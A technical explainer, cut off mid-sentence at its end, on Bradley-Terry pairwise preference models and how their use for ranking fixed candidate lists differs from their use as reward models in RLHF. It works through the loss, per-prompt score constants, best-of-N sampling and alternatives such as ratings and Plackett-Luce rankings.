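# Pairwise preference models as reward models: ranking a fixed list of candidates compared with ranking open-ended outputs

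## What a pairwise preference model is and the two ways it is used

A pairwise preference model predicts which of two candidates a judge would prefer. Fitting it to judgments of the form "this one is better than that one" produces a score for each candidate. For most of the last century, people used such models on finite lists of candidates, such as chess players, wines and academic journals. In the last decade, AI developers have also used them to build reward models. A reward model takes a prompt (the input to a language model) and a response (one text the model returns) and gives a single number, the score or reward, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers then train the language model to write responses with higher scores. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human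 Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

Ranking a list and training a language model use the same formula for different kinds of candidates. A chess federation can list its players before ranking starts, but nobody can list all the texts a language model might write, and people will have compared almost none of them.

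### Why people compare instead of giving marks

Judges can say which of two responses is better without using a rating scale. When they mark each response out of five, they use the scale differently, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4, and an average of their marks reflects the judges' habits as well as the quality of the response.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against pairwise comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, some of the 100 participants gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph, while others chose between the same items in pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings to compare the groups. On city distances, the people who gave numbers got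 the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for the people who compared directly. Advertising taglines have no true order, so the researchers counted disagreements between participants instead, and the rates were close, at 31% for scoring and 29% for comparing. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

Experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparing them and by rating them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the specialists' agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

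Comparisons also have drawbacks. Each one provides a single bit of information, and the resulting scores have arbitrary units, so Zhao and colleagues needed some ratings to map their rankings back to a five-point scale. The advantage of comparisons over ratings can also disappear once the data are used to train a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, while the best model trained on pairs scored 92.7. A model trained on both kinds of data scored 93.7. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) recommends using cheap ratings first to find the good items, then comparisons to rank the top few. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when candidates are close in quality, as they often are in RLHF.

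### What a preference pair looks like

Suppose a company that sells laundry products wants to answer the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and has four answers on file:

- Answer A: blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse in cold water, then wash.
- Answer B: the same advice spread over four paragraphs, most of it padding.
- Answer C: "Use cold water."
- Answer D: put the shirt straight into a hot wash, which tends to set the stain.

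The company shows a judge the question with answers A and C, and the judge picks A. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (C). The judge may be a person or another language model.

The label is purely relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. A judge comparing C with D will choose C even though C is a thin answer. Some interfaces also have the judge rate how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale for this, but the developers reduced each rating to "better" or "worse" before training.

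### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn such judgments into scores, most preference models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each candidate has one score and that the chance of one candidate beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If candidate $i$ has score $r_i$ and candidate $j$ has score $r_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

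The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference, usually written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The difference between two candidates' scores for the same prompt is called the margin. Candidates with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring candidate has a 73% chance of winning with a margin of 1, 88% with a margin of 2, and 95% with a margin of 3. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these chances, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

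The assumption allows the model to predict comparisons that nobody has made. Score gaps add, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1 (a gap of 1) and B beats C at the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C at odds of about 7.4 to 1. Real judges can violate this pattern by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a similar model that uses a normal curve instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the Bradley-Terry model itself in a 1929 paper on chess (some bibliographies date it to 1928). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

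### First use: ranking a known list

Say the laundry company only wants to put one of its four answers on a help page. It collects 100 judgments on each of the six possible pairs. A beats B in 73 of the 100 judgments on that pair, B beats C in 73, A beats C in 88, and so on. The scores that fit these results are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. The company publishes A, which completes the task.

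The output is a table of four numbers. As Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains, the fit gives each item one parameter and finds the values that make the observed results most likely. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the answers, so the same arithmetic would rank four chess players. Chess federations use a running version, the Elo system, which adjusts two players' scores after each game in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 0.1, a win for D over A would raise D's score and lower A's by about 0.095, because the model gave D only a 5% chance. A win for A would move the scores by 0.005 in the opposite direction. Hamilton and colleagues list applications to wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts. Public leaderboards rank chatbots in much the same way, from users' votes between two anonymous replies.

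### Second use: scoring whatever a language model writes

Now suppose the company wants a chatbot that answers any laundry question. The company needs a function that computes a score from a prompt and a response, because the chatbot will produce answers that are not in the table of scores.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. They then train it on preference pairs from many prompts, with a loss that pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The trained model will score any text, including a fifth answer about wine stains that no judge saw, an answer about candle wax, or a page of gibberish, whether or not the training pairs contained anything similar.

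The company can use that number to improve the chatbot itself. In this setting researchers call the language model in training the policy, and they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Policy optimisation means training the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective, as given in Lambert's chapter *Training Overview*, is

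$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the prompts $x$. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that training started from, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write the responses it now writes. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write some response, the penalty takes about 2.3β off that response's score. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (Some papers put 1/β in front of the penalty, which reverses the meaning.)

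Suppose the starting model can write only the four wine answers, with probabilities of 10% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 40% for D. We get the best policy under this objective by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. With β at 1, A rises to 43% and D falls to 9%. With β at 0.5, A rises to 75% and D falls to about 1%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach works at scale outside language. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices and trained simulated robots on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach one robot a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred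 the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Preference-based reward models are now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check, and they use learned preferences for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and clarity. Some reward models learn from ratings instead of pairs. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how well reward models select responses, focuses on six models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings.

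### Best-of-N, and three sets that are easy to confuse

A simpler way to use a reward model leaves the policy unchanged. The company can have the chatbot write sixteen answers to a customer's question, score them all, and send the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling, with N equal to 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call it simple and effective in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In the toy example, where the starting model writes answer A 10% of the time, sixteen attempts have about an 81% chance of including A at least once.

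Best-of-N has features of both uses. As with the help page, it ranks a short list and picks one item. But the list is new for every prompt, its members come from an open-ended space, and probably no judge has compared any of them. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a result by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the same objective as policy optimisation, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty.

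Much confusion about preference models comes from not distinguishing between the candidates that judges compared for the training data, the candidates that the model ranks in use, and all possible outputs.

| Use | Compared in training | Ranked in use | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Answers A to D | Answers A to D | Answers A to D |
| Best-of-N | Pairs of responses to many earlier prompts | N fresh responses to the current prompt | Any text the unchanged language model might write |
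| Policy optimisation | Pairs of responses to many earlier prompts | Every response the policy writes as it changes | Any text the changed policy might write |

For the fixed list, all three sets are the same, so a ranking that fits the judgments well is all that is needed. For a reward model, the sets differ in size by a very large factor. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries under 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^200 strings of that length. Nearly all of them are nonsense that a policy staying near its starting point will never write, but the reward model assigns a score to each.

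Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a reward model has to generalise from the responses that judges saw to unseen responses, new prompts and people other than the judges. How far it has to generalise depends on the use. Best-of-N draws its candidates from the unchanged language model, so if the training pairs also came from that model, the sixteen answers will mostly resemble texts that judges have compared. Policy optimisation changes the model that produces the candidates at every step, moving it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including by mistake, which is how overoptimisation begins. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy from writing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on. Their method also allows new comparisons to be collected on the trained policy's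 own summaries, after which the reward model is refitted and the policy trained again.

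## The pairwise training objective and what it can determine

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry model by searching for the scores that make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose a judge chose one candidate and rejected another. The model gave that outcome a probability of $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, here the chosen candidate's score minus the rejected one's. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of thousands of such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes lower numbers better. The loss for one comparison is therefore

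$$\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

A chess federation and a reward model developer can both minimise the sum of this loss over their comparisons. In the reward model version, which Lambert derives, a neural network produces the scores, and the two candidates in each comparison are responses to the same prompt.

### Surprising outcomes move the scores most

The slope of the loss is

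$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

Each training step raises the chosen candidate's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, the probability the model assigned to the opposite outcome.

| Margin before the comparison | Probability given to the observed outcome | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
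| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Elo updates follow the same rule, with the step size setting the scale.

When judges disagree about a pair, their choices push the margin in opposite directions, and training balances the two. If one candidate wins 8 comparisons out of 10, its wins push the margin up by $8(1-p)$ in total and its losses push it down by $2p$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of a win. These cancel at $p = 0.8$. When every candidate has its own score, the best fit makes each candidate's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, a condition that Halpern and colleagues trace back to Zermelo. A candidate that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. Developers handle such cases by stopping training early or penalizing large scores.

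### What the formula assumes about judges

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this loss from assumptions about judges. Each response has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each judge adds a personal bias to each of the two responses and picks the one with the higher total. The outcome looks random because the biases vary from judge to judge. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, which is the case when the biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions with the same spread. A Gumbel distribution resembles a bell curve with a longer right tail.

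If the difference between the biases instead follows a Gaussian distribution, the same argument leads to Thurstone's model. The two models are hard to tell apart at moderate margins but differ in how strongly an upset affects the scores. Under Bradley-Terry, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score margin never exceeds 1 in size for a single comparison, however wrong the prediction was. Under Thurstone's model, it keeps growing as the prediction gets worse, so one careless label on a lopsided pair can distort the scores more.

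Both versions treat disagreement as noise around a value that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues object that people may disagree because they want different things, in which case fitting one score settles the dispute between them. Both versions also assume that a judge's bias towards one response is unrelated to their bias towards another, which is often false.

### A chain of three candidates

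Among three new candidates, A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 8 of 10, and A and C are never compared. A win rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln 4 = 1.39$. With C's score set to 0, B scores 1.39 and A scores 2.77. The model then predicts that A beats C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Thurstone's model fitted to the same results gives 95%.

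No judge has compared A with C, so the 94% comes entirely from the assumption that score gaps add. Suppose the true figure is 60%, which could happen if C includes a useful warning that B also gives but A leaves out. Judges still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no cycle, but no set of scores can reproduce 80%, 80% and 60% together.

The training data don't reveal the error, because the model perfectly fits the pairs that judges compared. Collecting a thousand more comparisons of A with B and of B with C would only make the 94% look more certain. A standard confidence interval doesn't help either, because it reflects sampling error but assumes the formula is correct. With ten comparisons per pair, the 95% interval for A's chance against C runs from about 64% to 99%, which excludes the true value.

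The order is still correct in this example, so picking the best of the three still gives A. But the margin between A and C is wrong, at 2.77 instead of the 0.41 that a 60% win rate implies. In policy optimisation the margin determines how far the language model shifts from C towards A, so a margin of 2.77 would shift it much further than 0.41 would.

### The loss finds the closest available model

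Now suppose the developers do compare A with C ten times, and A wins six. Refitting gives A, B and C scores of 1.15, 0.58 and 0, the best fit the formula allows. The model now predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C, none of which matches the observed win rate.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what kind of compromise it is. Take one pair for which judges truly prefer the first candidate with probability $p$, while the model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is

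$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The term $H(p)$ measures how divided the judges are and does not depend on the scores, so training can reduce only the KL terms. The KL term is the same divergence that penalises a drifting policy, here measured between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, regardless of which side wins, and these weights form the comparison distribution. With enough data and full optimisation, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, with closeness measured on the pairs that judges compared. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

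If the true probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, minimizing the loss recovers them for every pair in the data. Pukdee and colleagues also give a test for whether the formula holds. It must be possible to assign each candidate a positive number so that the odds between any two compared candidates equal the ratio of their numbers. The chain fails this test because its two steps each have odds of 4 to 1, which would require odds of 16 to 1 between A and C, but the true odds are 1.5 to 1.

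If the formula does not hold, the scores depend on which pairs are compared and how often, as well as on what people prefer. Suppose the judges' preferences stay the same, but the developers compare A with C a hundred times instead of ten, and A wins 60. The scores for A, B and C become 0.51, 0.25 and 0. The prediction for A over C is now 62%, close to the true 60%, but the prediction for A over B has fallen from 64% to 56%, further from the true 80%.

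Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data. They made 16 items that served as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to generate the true scores. In one condition, the judgments followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In the other, the researchers altered the preference probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They then trained reward models on samples of different sizes.

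| Comparisons used | Error in scores, formula holds | Error in scores, formula fails | Error in predicted chances, formula holds | Error in predicted chances, formula fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Score error is the root mean square distance from the closest model, and prediction error is the average gap in predicted chances, in percentage points. In both conditions the scores approached the same target as the data grew. The predictions improved much less when the formula failed, and an error of 6.6 points remained after a thousandfold increase in data. The experiment is tiny and uses a deliberately designed violation, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how large the remaining error is in real preference data.

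### A separate constant for every prompt

Even when the formula holds and data are plentiful, the loss does not determine how scores compare across prompts. It depends only on margins, and in ordinary reward model training both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer about candle wax, but not to the answers about wine stains, would leave the loss unchanged. *Poolwise* proves that if $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any number that is the same for all responses to prompt $x$, then every margin within a prompt is unchanged, and so are the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking of responses to each prompt.

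The constant can also depend on a feature shared by all the compared responses to a prompt. If every answer to a question is in French, comparing them cannot show whether answering in French was a good idea. A reward model still has to output a number, so it assigns the shared feature some value based on its starting weights and what it learned on other prompts.

A fixed list can have a similar gap. If two chess leagues never play each other, the data determine the relative scores within each league but not the difference between the leagues. A few matches between them can provide an estimate if each league wins at least one. If one league wins them all, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, just as it does for a candidate that never loses. Prompts in a reward model's training data are like separate leagues, because responses to different prompts are not compared.

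The missing constants do not matter when picking the best of several responses to one prompt, as in best-of-N. They also cancel in the ideal solution to policy optimisation, because adding $c$ to every score for a prompt multiplies each response's weight $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. They may still affect training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) contains a proof that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can make different updates for two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt. PPO also learns to predict the average reward for each prompt, and shifting the rewards changes the initial error in those predictions.

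They cause more trouble when someone reads a score on its own. Suppose the laundry company wants to automatically send any answer that scores above a threshold and pass the other questions to a person. A threshold that suits wine stains may be useless for candle wax. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the RewardBench test responses, and that a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The same problem arises when choosing across prompts, for example when a developer wants to keep the best 10,000 of 100,000 answers as training data. *Poolwise* calculates that, depending on the constants, anywhere from none to almost all of the variation in scores can lie between prompts.

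One remedy is to add some absolute judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and learns from pairs, some of which are labeled "good", "normal" or "bad". For the 32-billion-parameter version, the labels raised the average score on three benchmarks only from 68.5 to 68.9. This gain is little evidence of whether the scores have become more meaningful on their own, because comparing responses to the same prompt cannot detect a constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

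### Comparing answers to different questions

Sun and colleagues propose having judges compare responses to different prompts. If enough comparisons link the prompts, the data determine the differences between the prompts' constants, leaving only one undetermined constant for the whole model.

Sun and colleagues defend comparing responses across prompts on the basis of label quality. Two responses sampled from the same language model for the same prompt are often about equally good, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs. In a simple version of Sun and colleagues' model, where response quality follows a bell curve, judges label about 67% of pairs correctly when the spread of quality is small relative to the noise in their judgments, and about 78% when that spread doubles. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general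 conditions, comparing across prompts gives labels at least as accurate on average.

The experiments used 40,000 simulated judgments per reward model. An existing reward model made the judgments and also measured the quality of the results. Training on cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt training across two datasets and six language models. To see why, the researchers scored ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. On the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. On the best-worst pairs, the advantage of cross-prompt training was smaller. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference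 data may have the same weakness.

The experiment's results may not hold for human judges. A reward model can score any two texts, but a person choosing between a good answer about wine stains and a mediocre poem must first decide what "better" means. If the simulated judge learned from same-prompt pairs, its comparisons across prompts also partly reflect the arbitrary constant it adds to each prompt's scores. The researchers evaluated every model by best-of-500 within a prompt, which does not test whether scores became comparable between prompts. Sun and colleagues also note that when two responses are far apart in quality, the better one wins nearly every time, which makes the size of the gap harder to estimate.

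### Learning only the order

The size of the margins doesn't matter for best-of-N. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, order consistency, which a reward model meets if it puts any two responses in the right order, even when its predicted win rates are wrong.

One way to pursue this goal is ordinary classification. The developer splits up the pairs, labels each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, and trains a classifier on these labels. The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. This method estimates a response's chance of winning against the responses it was paired with in the data. Because the inputs are not paired, the developer can use standard tools such as decision trees.

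Sun and colleagues compared classification with the Bradley-Terry loss in more than 12,000 training runs, varying the language model, the amount of data and the share of wrong labels. Classification generally gave better results, and its performance fell less as labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong; the researchers consider error rates between 5% and 38% realistic for people. The result is surprising because the simulated judges made their errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which should have favoured the matching loss. The difference is probably due to limited data and to the small models that the researchers trained on top of fixed text representations. Developers who retrain a whole language model as a reward model may get different results.

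Classification also sets the constant for each prompt, but arbitrarily. Every same-prompt pair has one response labelled 1 and one labelled 0, so the classifier is trained to treat half the responses to any prompt as good. A question with ten excellent answers gets about the same average score as one with ten terrible answers.

Order consistency is too weak a goal for policy optimisation with a KL penalty. Doubling every score keeps the order intact but has the same effect as halving β. In the wine-stain example, doubling the scores raised the probability of answer A from 43% to 75%. Stretching the scores unevenly can also change how the policy divides its probability among the remaining answers.

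### Learning from ratings

If judges give ratings, the developer can train the reward model by regression to predict them, using the squared difference between prediction and rating as the loss. As *Poolwise* points out, this fixes the constant for each prompt, because shifting all the scores for a prompt away from the judges' ratings increases the loss. A score of 4 can then be interpreted without comparing it to other scores, to the extent that judges use the scale consistently.

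*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Judges preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the ratings missed. Judges also marked each preference as slight, clear or strong, coded as 1, 2 or 3. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores this strength, and it scored 91.5 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for regression. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength raised the score to 92.7. Requiring the margin between the two responses' rewards to exceed the strength left the score at 91.5. When the model correctly puts a strongly preferred response ahead by a margin of 1, that version gives a loss of 2.13, whereas multiplying gives 0.94.

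Most of the gap between the two methods therefore came from information that the plain loss discards. The best model was trained on both kinds of data, starting with ratings. A model trained in the reverse order scored 92.2, worse than one trained on ratings alone. The researchers suggest that the Bradley-Terry model's scores, which ran from about −35 to 5, were a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

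### Learning from whole rankings

Judges can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67\times0.73 = 0.49.$$

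With only two candidates, Plackett-Luce is the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several advantages of learning from rankings, including that ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs separately. It also claims that such models learn an absolute reward scale, which is wrong for Plackett-Luce. Adding 100 to all three scores multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so training can't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt.

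ListNet, a method from search engine research, has the same limitation even though it can use ratings. In its usual form, it converts a list's ratings into shares that add up to one, does the same with the model's scores, and trains the model to make the two sets match. Ratings of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Ratings of 4, 3 and 2 become the same shares, so the model cannot learn that the second list was better overall.

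It is less clear whether rankings beat pairs in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed under Plackett-Luce. In their experiments, however, splitting the rankings into pairs and using Bradley-Terry ran faster and performed better. The same review cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that both models become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett-Luce is less fragile. For example, if A beats both B and C 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts an even match between B and C. If A's win rate against C is 99.9% instead, it predicts that B beats C 91% of the time.

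### What pairs cannot reveal

Suppose judges choose between two formal replies, F1 and F2, and a casual reply, C. Half of them prefer both F1 and F2 to C, and the other half prefer C to both. Everyone is indifferent between F1 and F2. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50/50, as it would if the judges had no preferences. Having judges choose from all three replies at once distinguishes the two cases. The divided judges pick C half the time and each formal reply a quarter of the time, while judges without preferences pick each reply a third of the time.

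The difference arises because someone who likes F1 tends to like F2. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under the conditions of its model, pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations but choices of the best from three can. Asking for three-way choices helps only if the developer also switches to a formula that allows for correlation. Plackett-Luce assumes independent biases, as Bradley-Terry does, and with equal scores it predicts that each reply will be chosen a third of the time, whatever the judges do.

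Pairwise choices also don't reliably show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose half the judges value one response 4 points above another and the other half value it 1 point below. If each judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response wins 63% of the time. It wins equally often if every judge values it about 0.5 points higher. The average benefit is 1.5 points in the first population and 0.5 in the second, but a single Bradley-Terry model fits a margin of about 0.5 to both. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that one comparison per judge cannot distinguish cases like these, and that under some structural conditions two comparisons per judge can. In a divided population, answers from the same judge are correlated, which developers can detect only if they record who made each judgment.

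## One score per candidate versus a function that scores any text

On a chess ladder or a chatbot leaderboard, every candidate has its own score, which training can set to any value. In a reward model, one neural network computes all the scores from the text, so adjusting the network to correct one response's score also changes the scores of others. The reliability of its score for an unseen text depends on how tightly the training comparisons constrain the network.

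### When comparisons determine a list of free scores

In the comparison graph, each candidate is a dot, and a line joins any two candidates that judges have compared. If the graph splits into separate pieces, the comparisons can't determine how scores in one piece relate to scores in another, as with the two chess leagues that never play each other.

Even if comparisons connect all the candidates, an unbeaten candidate has no finite score. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite scores. For every way of splitting the candidates into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. The loss then has one best set of finite scores, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them.

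Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum number of comparisons for estimating N scores from randomly chosen pairs, which grows in proportion to N log N. The best methods they cite need a number proportional to N log³ N. This is partly because random pairing leaves some candidates out for a long time. With 130 candidates, an average of one still has no match after 316 random comparisons (half of 130 times its natural logarithm).

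Chatbot leaderboards can collect enough votes to determine scores very precisely. Sun and colleagues give 2024 figures for Chatbot Arena of 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 matches each. A win rate over that many matches has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. However, users may partly be rewarding style.

Unlike candidates on a fixed list, each response in reward model data typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, and the graph consists of thousands of separate pairs. Ranking responses within a prompt doesn't require links between prompts, but it does require more than one vote per pair. If each response had its own free score, every chosen response would be unbeaten, so training would raise its score without limit and the fitted scores would only repeat the labels.

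### Using features to score newcomers

Sports analysts have a similar problem when a new team joins a league. They can predict its strength from features it shares with other teams, such as its budget or the make-up of its squad. In 1973 Springall built this idea into the Bradley-Terry model by making each score a weighted sum of features. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of features of candidate $y$ and $w$ is the list of weights, then

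$$r(y) = w\cdot\phi(y), \qquad P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(w\cdot(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))\big).$$

This is Bradley-Terry regression. Statisticians fit it as an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two candidates' features.

Each wine-stain answer can be described by its number of cleaning steps and its number of padding paragraphs. Answer A has four steps and no padding, B has the same four steps plus three paragraphs of padding, and C has one step and no padding. The earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 imply a weight of 2/3 for each step and −1/3 for each paragraph of padding. The model can now score a new answer with three steps and no padding, and it predicts that this answer would beat C 79% of the time and lose to A 66% of the time.

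The same model gives answer D, which recommends a hot wash, the same score as C, because both have one step and no padding. Judges preferred C in 73% of comparisons. The features omit the reason for that preference, so no choice of weights can reproduce it.

Using features keeps the number of unknowns from growing with the number of candidates. A table for 100,000 responses has 100,000 scores to estimate, whereas the regression has two weights, and every comparison in the dataset helps estimate them.

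### From hand-picked features to a language model

Reward models replace hand-picked features with a language model's internal representation, a list of typically thousands of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, which adds a final layer called a linear head that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts these weights and usually the rest of the network, which changes the features too.

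Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly enough, a neural network trained this way on fixed representations predicts preference probabilities correctly in the limit of unlimited data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks slowly, like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the representation and $s$ measures smoothness. With $s=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, a thousand times more data lowers the bound by less than 3%. Reward models work much better than this in practice, probably because real responses vary in far fewer ways than the representation allows. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

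How the network turns text into a score also affects how well it ranks unseen text. Razin and colleagues compared the linear head with an implicit reward model, which has no extra layer and bases its reward on how much more likely the trained language model is to write the response than a reference model is. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and answers, using the same loss and six starting models. The linear head usually ranked responses more accurately on UltraFeedback's own test set and on paraphrased or translated versions of it. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

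Razin and colleagues argue that implicit models do worse because they rely more on the particular words in a response. They show mathematically that raising an implicit model's reward for one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. They also tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the correct route over an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the linear head, but it could not write any correct routes itself.

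### Measuring how well the comparisons constrain the scores

Two comparison graphs can both be in one piece and still differ in how well they determine the scores. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the connectivity degree. Take two possible sets of scores, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two scores for candidate $i$. Connectivity is

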